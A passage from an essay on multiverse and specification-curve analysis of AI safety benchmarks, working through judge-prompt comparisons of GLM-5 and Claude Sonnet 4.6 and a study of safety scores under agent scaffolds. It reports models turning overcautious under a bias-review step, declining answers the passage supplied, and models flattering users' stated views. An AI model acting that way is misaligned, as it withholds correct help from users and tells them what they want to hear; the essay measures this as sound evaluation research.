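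Only equally justified options belong in the same multiverse. If there are five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better in every case, then only 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified. The other 31 will dominate any median or percentage, so a large multiverse can look thorough while hiding the best estimate.

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raises depression, with a true standardised effect of 0.20. They first tried every combination of the available inflammation measures, sets of control variables and outlier rules, as a researcher might do mechanically. The median effect across the resulting 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so a reader would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

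Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the estimate. When the researchers left fatigue out and kept only well-justified options for the other choices, six specifications remained. Their estimated effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, somewhat below 0.20 because the blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly.

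With real data, a researcher might not know what role fatigue plays. Perhaps inflammation causes fatigue, which causes depression. Del Giudice and Gangestad treat whether to include fatigue as an uncertain choice, so they ran a second set of six specifications that included it. The effects in that set ranged from −0.04 to 0.01. They kept the two sets apart because an average would be wrong whichever account was true. More analysis of the same data couldn't show which one was, but a new experiment might.

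*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) states the same requirement formally: all specifications must estimate a common target quantity, or at least comparable ones.

The table applies the sorting to three choices from earlier sections.

| Choice | Options | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Two wordings that annotators agree mean the same | Equivalent | Same definition of harm |
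| Judge prompt | "Any compliance" or "usable instructions" | Non-equivalent | Different definitions of harm |
| Judge prompt | Claim-by-claim or overall assessment | Uncertain | Same definition, perhaps applied differently |
| Threshold | Whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts | Equivalent | An arbitrary convention |
| Threshold | Cut-off at general background or at usable instructions | Non-equivalent | Different amounts of help |
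| Threshold | 30 or 40, when nobody has read the responses in between | Uncertain | The scores have no established meaning |
| Attempts | Two sets of random seeds for 50 attempts | Equivalent | Same number of chances |
| Attempts | One attempt or the best of 50 | Non-equivalent | Different users |

A choice can move from one kind to another as evidence comes in. If an evaluator reads a sample of the responses that scored between 30 and 40 and finds that nearly all are harmful, the threshold of 30 is a worse measure and should be dropped. Two judge prompts with the same meaning are no longer equivalent if one agrees with human labels far more often.

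Short and colleagues accept a wider set of specifications when the aim is to find out why published results in a field disagree. It then makes sense to include every specification that researchers defensibly use, equivalent or not. SafetyRepro, with its 612 cells, is closest to this kind of study. The cells show how much evaluators' choices can matter, but their average would not be a good estimate of any model's safety.

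### A curve from twelve judge prompts

Zhang's study tests 12 judge prompts on one fixed set of responses with one judge model, so it is small enough to work through in full. One claim it can test is that GLM-5 gives harmful answers to HarmBench requests more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result for each prompt is GLM-5's harmful rate minus Sonnet's, so a positive number means GLM-5 has the higher rate. For example, the first claim-by-claim prompt that uses an expert persona gives rates of 7.9% and 5.8%, a difference of 2.1 points.

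The 12 differences, sorted from lowest to highest, form a specification curve. The columns on the right show which choices produced each difference, as the grid under a specification-curve plot does.

| GLM-5 minus Sonnet, in points | Assessment | Expert persona | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | Overall | Yes | 1 |
| −0.2 | Overall | Yes | 2 |
| 0.0 | Overall | No | 1 |
| 0.2 | Overall | Yes | 3 |
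| 0.9 | Overall | No | 2 |
| 1.2 | Overall | No | 3 |
| 2.1 | Claim by claim | Yes | 1 |
| 2.4 | Claim by claim | Yes | 3 |
| 3.5 | Claim by claim | Yes | 2 |
| 3.6 | Claim by claim | No | 2 |
| 3.7 | Claim by claim | No | 1 |
| 7.2 | Claim by claim | No | 3 |

Nine differences are positive, two are negative and one is zero. The median is 1.65 points, halfway between 1.2 and 2.1, and the range is 9 points. The flip rate is 2/12, or 0.17.

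The second column is more informative than any of these summaries. GLM-5 is behind on all six claim-by-claim prompts, by 3.75 points on average. On the six overall prompts, the average difference is 0.05 points, practically a tie. Persona and wording matter less. The average difference is 1.0 points with a persona and 2.8 without, and the three wordings average 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8.

The same prompts affected the harmful rates themselves differently, with wording causing most of the variation. Wording 3 made the judge stricter with both models, so much of its effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The effect of assessment type doesn't cancel out, because it is larger for Sonnet. Both models average about 17% under the overall prompts, but under the claim-by-claim prompts GLM-5 falls only to 14.9% while Sonnet falls to 11.2%. An evaluator should therefore build the curve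 from the result that the claim is about.

It isn't clear why claim-by-claim assessment favours Sonnet. Perhaps Sonnet's borderline responses are suspicious as a whole but contain no single claim that would help anyone. Or the judge may be more lenient on Sonnet's claims because it is also Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it favours its own responses under every prompt, all 12 differences are too high, and rewording the prompt would not reveal this because a multiverse only tests the choices that vary in it.

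Until someone compares the verdicts with human labels, the type of assessment is best treated as an uncertain choice. The results should then be reported as two curves of six results each, with medians of 3.55 and 0.1 points, because the pooled median of 1.65 lies between the two groups and doesn't represent either.

Zhang also ran a version with three judge models, but gave each judge different prompts. GLM-5 used all the prompts in wording 3 and labelled 14.2% of responses harmful on average, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. That could mean GLM-5 is a stricter judge, but wording 3 also led to more harmful labels when Sonnet was the only judge. To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording, an evaluator would have to run every judge with every prompt, which makes 36 specifications, or assign prompts to judges at random.

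### Testing the whole curve

Most of the 12 differences are small compared with sampling noise. If we treat the two models' results as independent, each difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Only the largest difference, 7.2 points, has a 95% interval clearly above zero (1.4 to 13.0). The 3.5-point difference is borderline, and the other ten intervals include zero. A joint test can show whether the 12 results together are stronger evidence than any one of them.

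In the hurricane study, the researchers could shuffle the names because any storm could have received any name. In a comparison of two models, the evaluator can swap the models instead. If there is no difference between them, it shouldn't matter which response to a request came from which model. The test works like this:

1. For each request, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the two models' responses, so that GLM-5 gets the verdicts on Sonnet's response and Sonnet gets the verdicts on GLM-5's. All 12 verdicts on a response move together.
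2. Recompute the 12 differences, then their median and the share that are positive.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled median is at least as far from zero as the real one, in either direction. Do the same for the share of results with the same sign.

The proportions in the last step are the p-values. Simonsohn and colleagues count a shuffled result that exactly equals the real one as half. Such ties are common for the share of positive results, which can take only 13 values here. If the judge's output on a response was unreadable, as 4.6% of outputs were in Zhang's study, the missing score moves with the response. If some requests are near-copies, the evaluator should swap them as a group.

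The test requires the verdicts on each request, but the published table gives only totals. The curve probably wouldn't pass, though. Counting the 12 results as independent confirmations would make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each of the 11 nonzero results were an independent coin toss, nine or more would be positive only 3.3% of the time.

The 12 results aren't independent, because every prompt judges the same 400 pairs of responses. If GLM-5 happened to give a few unusually bad answers in this sample, they will count against it under most of the prompts. If all 12 prompts gave identical verdicts, the 12 differences would always have the same sign, and the other 11 results would add nothing to the first. Swapping the 12 verdicts on each pair together keeps this overlap in the shuffled data. Swapping them separately for each prompt would remove it and make the real curve look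 far more unusual than it is.

A standard formula shows how much the overlap costs. If K results have equal variance and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as an average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent results. The correlation between Zhang's differences isn't published, but the prompts' verdicts had an average kappa of 0.62 with each other, so 0.6 is a plausible guess. With K = 12, that gives 12/7.6, or about 1.6 independent results. The average of the 12 differences is 1.9 points. Treated as independent, they would give a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.3 points, which excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.6, the interval is −2.0 to 5.8. Comparing the models' results request by request might narrow it somewhat. More judge prompts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or 1.7, independent results. More requests would.

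The hurricane curve shows the same thing on a larger scale. Almost 99% of its estimates had the predicted sign, yet 16% of shuffled datasets were at least as one-sided. Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed a field experiment in which employers received made-up résumés with either distinctively Black names or other names. All 90 specifications found fewer callbacks for the Black names, and 85 were significant. The joint test strongly supported the finding when it used the median estimate, a gap of 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002), but the p-value was 0.125 when it used only the share of estimates with the same sign. Counting signs is therefore a weak test when specifications overlap, and an evaluator who reports it should also report the median.

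The joint test is less vulnerable than the individual tests to violated assumptions. In a simulation in the supplement to their 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues generated data with no effect and ran five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, instead of 5%. The joint test, which compared the real curve with resampled ones, gave false positives at or just above the 5% rate. The resampled curves come from the same faulty calculations as the real one, so those errors don't make the real curve look unusual.

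If a curve passes, the evaluator can say that the results as a whole are hard to explain by chance, but not which specifications are right. Short and colleagues describe newer methods that also test each specification while limiting the risk of even one false positive across the set. None of these tests corrects for a biased judge.

The share of positive results depends on which prompts someone chose to write, so it isn't a probability either. Nine of 12 doesn't mean a 75% chance that GLM-5 is the more harmful model. If someone added six more claim-by-claim prompts and they also gave positive results, the share would rise to 15 of 18, or 83%, with no new responses from either model.

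## What multiverse analyses of AI systems have found

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, which receives a question and answers it. Many products instead put the model inside a scaffold that gives it tools, has a second copy check its work or splits the task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores still hold inside a scaffold, and used specification curves to see how much the answer depended on the choice of analysis. Several headline numbers changed between Gringras's February description of the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and the revised paper of October 2026. The results below are from the October version unless stated otherwise.

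### The scaffolding study

Gringras tested six models in the versions available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ: 800 questions about short passages where a stereotype suggests an answer
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions that invite common misconceptions
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined: 500 requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful
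- a sycophancy test: 500 questions in which a user describes their views before asking for the model's opinion

All the questions are multiple choice except the XSTest and OR-Bench requests. Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, and a separate call, or worker, answers each one. Each worker receives only its own sub-question. A final call, which also receives the original question, combines the answers.

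Gringras collected 62,808 responses and excluded 2,696 that were empty, unscorable or produced under the wrong conditions. The table pools the remaining 60,112 across models and benchmarks.

| | Safe responses | Difference from direct use, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

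Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use. The effects of ReAct and the critic are statistically significant but fall within that margin. This is possible because a large study can detect a difference too small to matter.

The pooled results are equivalent partly because opposite effects cancel out. The critic raised Llama's overall score by 3.8 points and lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by 3.9 each. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to direct use within the margin. A developer can't conclude from the pooled result that adding a critic to a particular model is harmless.

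### What the two curves show

Before collecting the data, Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the results. They cover scoring, the statistical model, which data to include, how to clean the responses, and the settings of the models and scaffolds. Examples include which model acts as judge, whether partial compliance counts as safe, and how many times the critic may ask for a revision. Combining every listed option would give about 5.4 billion specifications. In the preregistration, Gringras planned 500 shuffles of the data and between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, but the published curves have 18 and 384 specifications.

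The primary curve of 18 combines three choices:

- benchmarks: all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench
- models: all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek
- unreadable answers: count them as unsafe or leave them out

Each specification gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds in direct use. A value below 1 means the scaffold lowers measured safety. For map-reduce, the pooled rates of safe responses are 68.6% with the scaffold and 75.9% in direct use. These correspond to odds of 2.18 and 3.15, a ratio of 0.69. Adjusting for model and benchmark lowers the ratio to 0.64.

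Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. The exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, and 256 of its 384 specifications included map-reduce. Of those 256, 249 had an odds ratio below 1, and 233 (91%) had one significantly below 1.

The result therefore holds under every change in the primary curve and nearly every change in the exploratory one. The check that leaves out Opus matters most for trust in the study, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains highly significant.

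Still, 18 out of 18 specifications is weaker support than it sounds, because they overlap heavily and all three choices concern which data to count. This hardly matters for map-reduce, since its main estimate alone is far outside what chance would produce.

The critic's result is much less stable. The main analysis found a small loss, and the critic's effect was significant in 15 of the 18 primary specifications. In the exploratory curve, however, 74.2% of specifications showed a significant improvement. Someone who read only one curve could reach the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the other.

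This may be because the critic's effect differed by benchmark. It improved TruthfulQA scores by about 4 points and sycophancy scores by 2, but lowered BBQ scores by about 7.5. The sign of the average therefore depends on how much weight BBQ gets and which of its questions count. Some BBQ passages are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown", while others state the answer clearly. With a critic, accuracy rose from 96.6% to 98.5% on the ambiguous passages and fell from 84.7% to 67.4% on the clear ones. One of the 29 listed choices is whether to use only the ambiguous passages or both kinds, and here it changes the sign of the effect. The two options aren't equivalent, because wrong answers on ambiguous passages can reveal stereotyping, while wrong answers on clear ones can also come from too much caution.

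A follow-up experiment supports the explanation that the models were too cautious. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Compared with direct use, a strongly worded review for bias lowered BBQ scores in all six models, by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). On the clear passages, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models became less willing to give an answer the passage had supplied, which is a better description of the result than the February account's heading that reviewing for bias makes bias worse. A similar review for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points, so extra review isn't harmful in general.

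### Reversals outside the primary curve

Gringras held the answer format and scoring method constant in the primary curve, but changing them produced some of the study's largest differences. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions twice, once with the options shown and once in their own words. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it. The table includes two comparison tests that don't measure safety.

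| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences reflect changes in both the answer format and the scoring method. Software compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce the same gains on the safety tests. The February account argued that this was unlikely, because a lenient judge should have raised scores on the comparison tests too. The October paper acknowledges that the comparison tests can't rule it out, since the judge used a different rubric for each benchmark. An automated check of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but no one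 has rescored the answers by hand.

The format also changed which model seemed least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1% of answers non-sycophantic against 42.1% for Opus, while Opus led in the open-ended format, with 75.0% against 60.0%. The choice of questions may explain part of this reversal, because the experiment used only 70 sycophancy questions, and Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5% on the main study's 500, which were also multiple choice. Still, the size of the format effect clearly varies between models, from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus.

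The scoring method mattered most for the XSTest and OR-Bench requests. An early version of the paper used a program that searched for refusal phrases, although the preregistration had specified a language-model judge. When Gringras switched to the judge, the two methods agreed only weakly over 11,622 responses (kappa = 0.35). The program often labelled long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance.

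Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Under keyword scoring, DeepSeek's performance on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points, but under the judge's scoring it rose by 3.6, the only result to change sign. The judge's scoring also eliminated an apparent 28.6-point drop in agreement and lowered the apparent rate at which sub-questions leaked information from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces refusals of harmless requests, hardly changed, with a drop of 15.3 points under keyword scoring and 13.7 under the judge's.

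The evidence that the judge was the better scorer is good but incomplete. The judge's labels matched those of a second judge, Opus 4.6, 94.7% of the time (kappa of 0.86). But kappa for these requests was only 0.49 on a small sample checked by GPT-5.2. The study has no human labels to settle which judge was right.

Gringras also found two bugs while testing commercial scaffolding software. The 48-point gap mentioned earlier came from a program that looked for a single capital letter and took the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer. The bug affected the two scaffolds very differently because one tended to reply with a letter and the other wrote sentences beginning "I can determine". Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. The second bug left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model appeared to choose "unknown". Gringras caught both by reading the prompts and responses. The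 specification curves would not have revealed them, because every specification used the same method of extracting answers.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, but the effect varied between models. The last column of the table shows how often a model's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

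| Model | Non-sycophantic, direct use | Non-sycophantic, map-reduce | Change, in points | User's views mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 25.8% |

The changes for Opus and Llama differ by 35.6 points, and both changes are too large to be sampling noise on 500 questions. Opus also falls from first place to third. An evaluator who reported only the average would tell both developers that the scaffold makes no difference.

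The last column may explain why the models differed. The two models that mentioned the user's views in more than half of cases became more sycophantic, while the three that mentioned them in less than a third became less sycophantic. When Opus mentioned those views, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Perhaps a worker that doesn't know the user's views can't tailor its answer to them. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that lead a model to mention the user's politics may also be the ones that encourage it to agree. An experiment that removed the user's views from the sub-questions would be a better test.

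### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Most of the loss from map-reduce comes from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA (19.3 points) and BBQ (about 8). Gringras recorded the text each call received. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the original options.

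Suppose a question asks which of four statements about a myth is true. A worker that never sees the statements may write a reasonable answer that matches none of them, or repeat the myth because nothing prompted it to consider the alternative. The final call then has to pick an option based on inadequate information. The benchmark records a wrong answer, even if the model would have chosen correctly had it seen the options.

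Two further results fit this explanation. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, scores on 200 questions changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0, so longer reasoning alone isn't the cause. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, a commercial version of map-reduce that showed workers the original question lowered the score by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28. The difference is 12 answers, and the two versions also used different prompts.

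How much of the loss comes from missing options is unknown. In February, Gringras estimated that restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. The October paper withdraws that estimate because the runs with and without options didn't use matching sets of cases. It calls missing options a plausible explanation for part of the loss.

The format experiment can't explain the gap either. Models did better on open-ended versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA, so the change in format alone should have raised their scores. Splitting the question probably lowers scores by separating it from the passage or from the user's actual request. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek chose a biased answer on 28.9% of ambiguous BBQ questions, up from 2.7%. A company using this scaffold would get those wrong answers whatever their cause, but they aren't good evidence that DeepSeek itself is more biased than its score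 without the scaffold implies.

### From February to October

The main result did not change between the two versions, but several others did.

| | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Effect of map-reduce, in points | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Format gap on sycophancy, in points | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Format gap on BBQ, in points | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Composite reliability (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
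| Findings that keyword scoring would have distorted | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Composite reliability estimates how consistently a single combined safety score would rank the models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). An appendix to the October paper reports 0.00 before the data exclusions and 0.251 after, so the exclusions explain the change. The largest excluded group was 2,000 sycophancy responses mislabeled as coming from Gemini 3 Pro when they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

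In February, mislabelled responses had given Gemini 3 Pro a non-sycophancy score of 6.0%, the lowest of the six models. On the other three benchmarks, 89.6% of its direct responses were safe, so the benchmarks appeared to contradict each other more than they did. The same error made all three scaffolds appear to reduce sycophancy, by 2.1 to 2.5 points on average. With the mislabelled responses excluded, only the critic has a significant effect.

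In the February account, Gringras concluded from the reliability estimate of zero that reporting benchmarks separately was "a mathematical necessity". The interval around that estimate ran up to 0.752, so it did not support such a strong claim, and the October interval is even wider. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether a combined score would be useless or quite good. Gringras now concludes only that this evidence doesn't justify basing a release decision on a combined score.

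The October paper does not explain the smaller BBQ gap, but its counts narrow down the possible causes. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, a gain of 68 correct answers (from 498 to 566 out of 600). Across all five tests, the number of correct multiple-choice answers rose from 738 to 772 in each of the experiment's two set-ups. That is also a total gain of 68, so the whole change comes from BBQ questions in multiple-choice form.

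The original figures also conflict with the main study, since they imply that models got only about 76% of the ambiguous multiple-choice questions right, compared with 96.6% in the main study's direct condition. If all 68 extra answers were to ambiguous questions, the corrected figure would be 97%. This suggests that a scoring fault marked correct "unknown" answers as wrong, although the counts alone can't prove it. The February claim that changing the format moved bias scores by 16 points was probably mostly an error, and the remaining gap is similar to the one on TruthfulQA.

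Both versions compare the effects of benchmark and scaffold choice. In October, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the benchmark figure reflects difficulty, because models give the desired answer to about 91% of BBQ questions and 34% of sycophancy questions. Greater difficulty alone lowers every model's score without changing the ranking. Interactions, which measure how much the effect of one choice depends on another, are more relevant to reversals. The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variation, and the one between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5%.

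### Earlier multiverses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers had used the method before it reached safety benchmarks. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) dealt with a problem that Gringras's curves avoid, which is that nobody can run every specification when settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range. Bell and colleagues ran a limited number and used a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the results in between and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They then chose further specifications where a new result would be most informative. Their aim was to map where a claim holds and where it fails, rather than to find the settings with the best score, as in ordinary tuning.

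The paper on the training algorithm dispute described earlier also applied multiverse analysis to conflicting research on how the learning rate affects the loss of accuracy on new data that can result from training in large batches.

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied multiverse analysis to fairness, using the example of a system that predicts whether people in vulnerable groups have public health insurance. The researchers calculated fairness and accuracy for each combination of decisions about building and evaluating the system. Changing only the evaluation could give the same trained model vastly different fairness scores. A company could therefore make a discriminatory system look fair without altering it, which the researchers call fairness hacking. Publishing all the results makes this harder, because readers can see whether the reported score is typical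 or among the most favorable.

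## Whether the method is workable: objections, replies and cost

A specification curve reports many results instead of one chosen result, but researchers still have to choose which specifications to include. Critics also question what the pooled results mean and whether the method is worth the resources it requires.

### Who chooses the specifications?

Two teams ran specification curves on the same surveys about screen use and teenage wellbeing and reached opposite conclusions. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three large surveys from the United States and Britain, covering 355,358 adolescents. They found that more screen use goes with lower wellbeing, but the link is too small to justify a change in policy. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reran the analysis and concluded that the link between social media use and lower wellbeing is substantial for girls.

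Both teams measured the link with a standardised coefficient, β. A β of −0.1 means that teenagers whose screen use is one standard deviation higher have wellbeing a tenth of a standard deviation lower. According to *Improving Transparency*, the version of the 2019 study in Orben's thesis, the median β in the three surveys was −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. Twenge and colleagues got the same results with the original settings. They then analysed social media and other activities separately instead of combining them with television, separated girls from boys, dropped control variables that screen use might affect, and gave each wellbeing scale equal weight. With these changes, the medians for girls and social media were between −0.11 and −0.24.

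Both analyses show a negative link, but the teams drew opposite conclusions about its strength. The first team found it about as weak as the link between wellbeing and eating potatoes, while the second found it stronger than the link between wellbeing and binge drinking or hard drug use.

A multiverse gives more weight to whatever has more specifications, which is easy to overlook. In the British survey, adolescents answered 24 questions about their wellbeing and their caregivers answered 25. Orben allowed any combination of questions from one group to serve as the measure of wellbeing. Since n questions have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, the caregivers' one extra question gives them twice as many specifications, or two thirds of the total of 603,979,752, though it doesn't make their answers twice as credible. This weighting matters because the median β was about zero for caregivers' answers and −0.046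 for adolescents'.

Orben ran only 20,004 of these specifications, some chosen by hand and the rest at random, and split them almost equally between the two groups. A simple random sample would have given caregivers two thirds of the weight, and the median would probably have been closer to zero than the reported −0.032.

The best reply to this objection is that the dispute became specific. If each team had published a single analysis, readers would have seen a small number and a larger one, with little to explain the difference. Because the first team documented its choices, the second could reproduce the result and then show what changed it. Some of the four changes are easy to judge once the claim is clear, since data on boys watching television can't test a claim about girls and social media. Whether a control variable is a cause or an effect of screen use is harder to settle, and running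 more specifications won't help.

Disclosing the list of options doesn't guarantee that researchers will agree on it. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis. Safety evaluators can reduce the problem by asking someone who expects the opposite result to add options before anyone scores the responses.

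### What do the pooled results mean?

The answer depends on why someone runs the analysis. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, separate three uses:

- **Critique.** The analyst shows that a published study could have come out differently. The multiverse can include anything the original researchers might plausibly have done, even analyses with different estimands.
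- **Persuasion.** The analyst tries to convince readers that a result is solid. Rohrer did this in 2017 with a study of birth order and personality, in which the vast majority of specifications showed no significant effect for almost every trait. It works only if the results nearly all agree and readers accept the list, which did not happen with screen use.
- **Inference.** The analyst doesn't know the right analysis and hopes the multiverse will supply the answer. This requires every specification to have the same estimand, and it is the use that worries Rohrer and colleagues most.

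SafetyRepro's 612 cells serve as a critique, and Gringras's map-reduce curves serve mainly to persuade. Using Zhang's 12 judge prompts to decide whether GLM-5 is more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be inference, which needs the strictest list.

A recent dispute in political science shows what happens when researchers read a critique as inference. In 2025 Ganslmeier and Vlandas published a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications, counted how many gave significant results in each direction, and concluded that findings in the field are not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated regression assumptions. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg began the reanalysis by choosing a clear estimand, and the models that estimand ruled out had produced much of the variation.

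Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe the disagreement as a choice between treating the spread of estimates in a multiverse as meaningful on its own and always reading an estimate together with the choices behind it. In their rejoinder, Ganslmeier and Vlandas moved towards the second reading and stressed that the method shows which assumptions matter most. That more modest claim survives Auspurg's criticism, but the claim about the whole field does not. Running more specifications doesn't help either, because if one of two options for a single choice is wrong, half of the specifications are wrong, whether there are 32 or 3.6 billion.

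Pooling can make a false result look certain. *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) shows that the joint test on the median can give a false positive 100% of the time. Suppose an effect is really zero, but leaving out an important control variable produces an estimate of 0.30. The median of the two estimates is 0.15. More data narrows the interval around 0.15, so in a large enough study the test will always reject zero.

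Semken and Rossell propose weighting each set of control variables by how well the data support it and reporting separate estimates for different activities and outcomes. On the screen-use data, they found links that differ by device, by gender, and by whether teenagers or parents assess wellbeing. The weighting is possible because survey data can show whether a control variable predicts wellbeing. It has no direct equivalent for judge prompts, because a model's responses can't show which definition of harm is right.

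Readers may also be tempted to treat the share of favourable specifications as a probability. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the alternative of treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however few specifications produce it. DeepSeek V3 met a 20% limit on harmful responses under three of Zhang's 12 judge prompts, so on this reading the evaluation has not settled whether the model meets the limit.

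This reading makes sense for a release decision, where wrongly passing a model may do more harm than delaying it. But a single bad specification can block a model, so each one needs as much scrutiny as if it were the only analysis. Few readers can give hundreds of analyses that much attention. A graph of that many is also hard to read, and Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 250 of their 1,728 hurricane specifications. Linde and colleagues propose instead a decision tree that shows only the choices that change the estimates most.

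### What does it cost?

The compute needed to vary a design choice depends mainly on whether the model must generate new responses. Recomputing a score from saved responses and verdicts takes almost none. A new judge prompt requires another verdict on every saved response, and a new template or scenario requires both new responses and new verdicts. The joint test adds no model calls because it only shuffles existing verdicts.

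Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 10,276 reasoning traces, or about half a cent each. Ten judge prompts would therefore cost about $490. In general, the cost of running every combination is

R × G × (g + J × j)

where R is the number of responses per setting, G the number of settings that need new responses, J the number of judge prompts, g the price of one response and j the price of one verdict.

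The table uses Young's price per verdict and 10,276 responses per setting. Young gives no price for generating responses, so the last two columns assume 1 cent for a chat response and $1 for an agent's attempt at a long task.

| Design | Judging | Generating chat responses | Generating agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 setting, 10 judge prompts | $490 | $103 | $10,276 |
| 12 settings, 10 judge prompts (120 specifications) | $5,879 | $1,233 | $123,312 |
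| 20 of the 120 specifications, at random | $980 | about $1,050 | about $105,000 |
| 4 of the 12 settings, all 10 judge prompts | $1,960 | $411 | $41,104 |

For a chat model, even the full design costs about $7,100, which is affordable for a developer but perhaps not for a student. For agents, generation dominates. (Judging would also cost more than the table shows, because agents' transcripts are longer.)

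Running a random 20 of the 120 specifications cuts the judging cost by five sixths but saves little on generation. Those 20 will include about ten of the 12 settings on average, so the evaluator still has to generate most of the responses. When generation is expensive, it's better to sample the settings and use every judge prompt on each one, though the evaluator then learns less about the effect of the settings than about the effect of the judge prompt.

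Generating 1,000 responses per setting instead of 10,276 would also cut generation costs by 90%, but it would raise the standard error of a 70% rate from about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a template that moves the score by 20 points, but not to rank two models 2 points apart.

Some designs require generating more responses than are judged. Young's traces, for example, included only cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Testing 12 models on 498 questions with five hints takes 29,880 runs, and rewording every hint would mean repeating them all. It therefore makes sense to start with the choices that can be tested on saved responses, such as the wording of the judge prompt. If equivalent judge prompts reverse the verdict, the evaluator should fix the judge before paying for new runs.

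### AI agents as analysts

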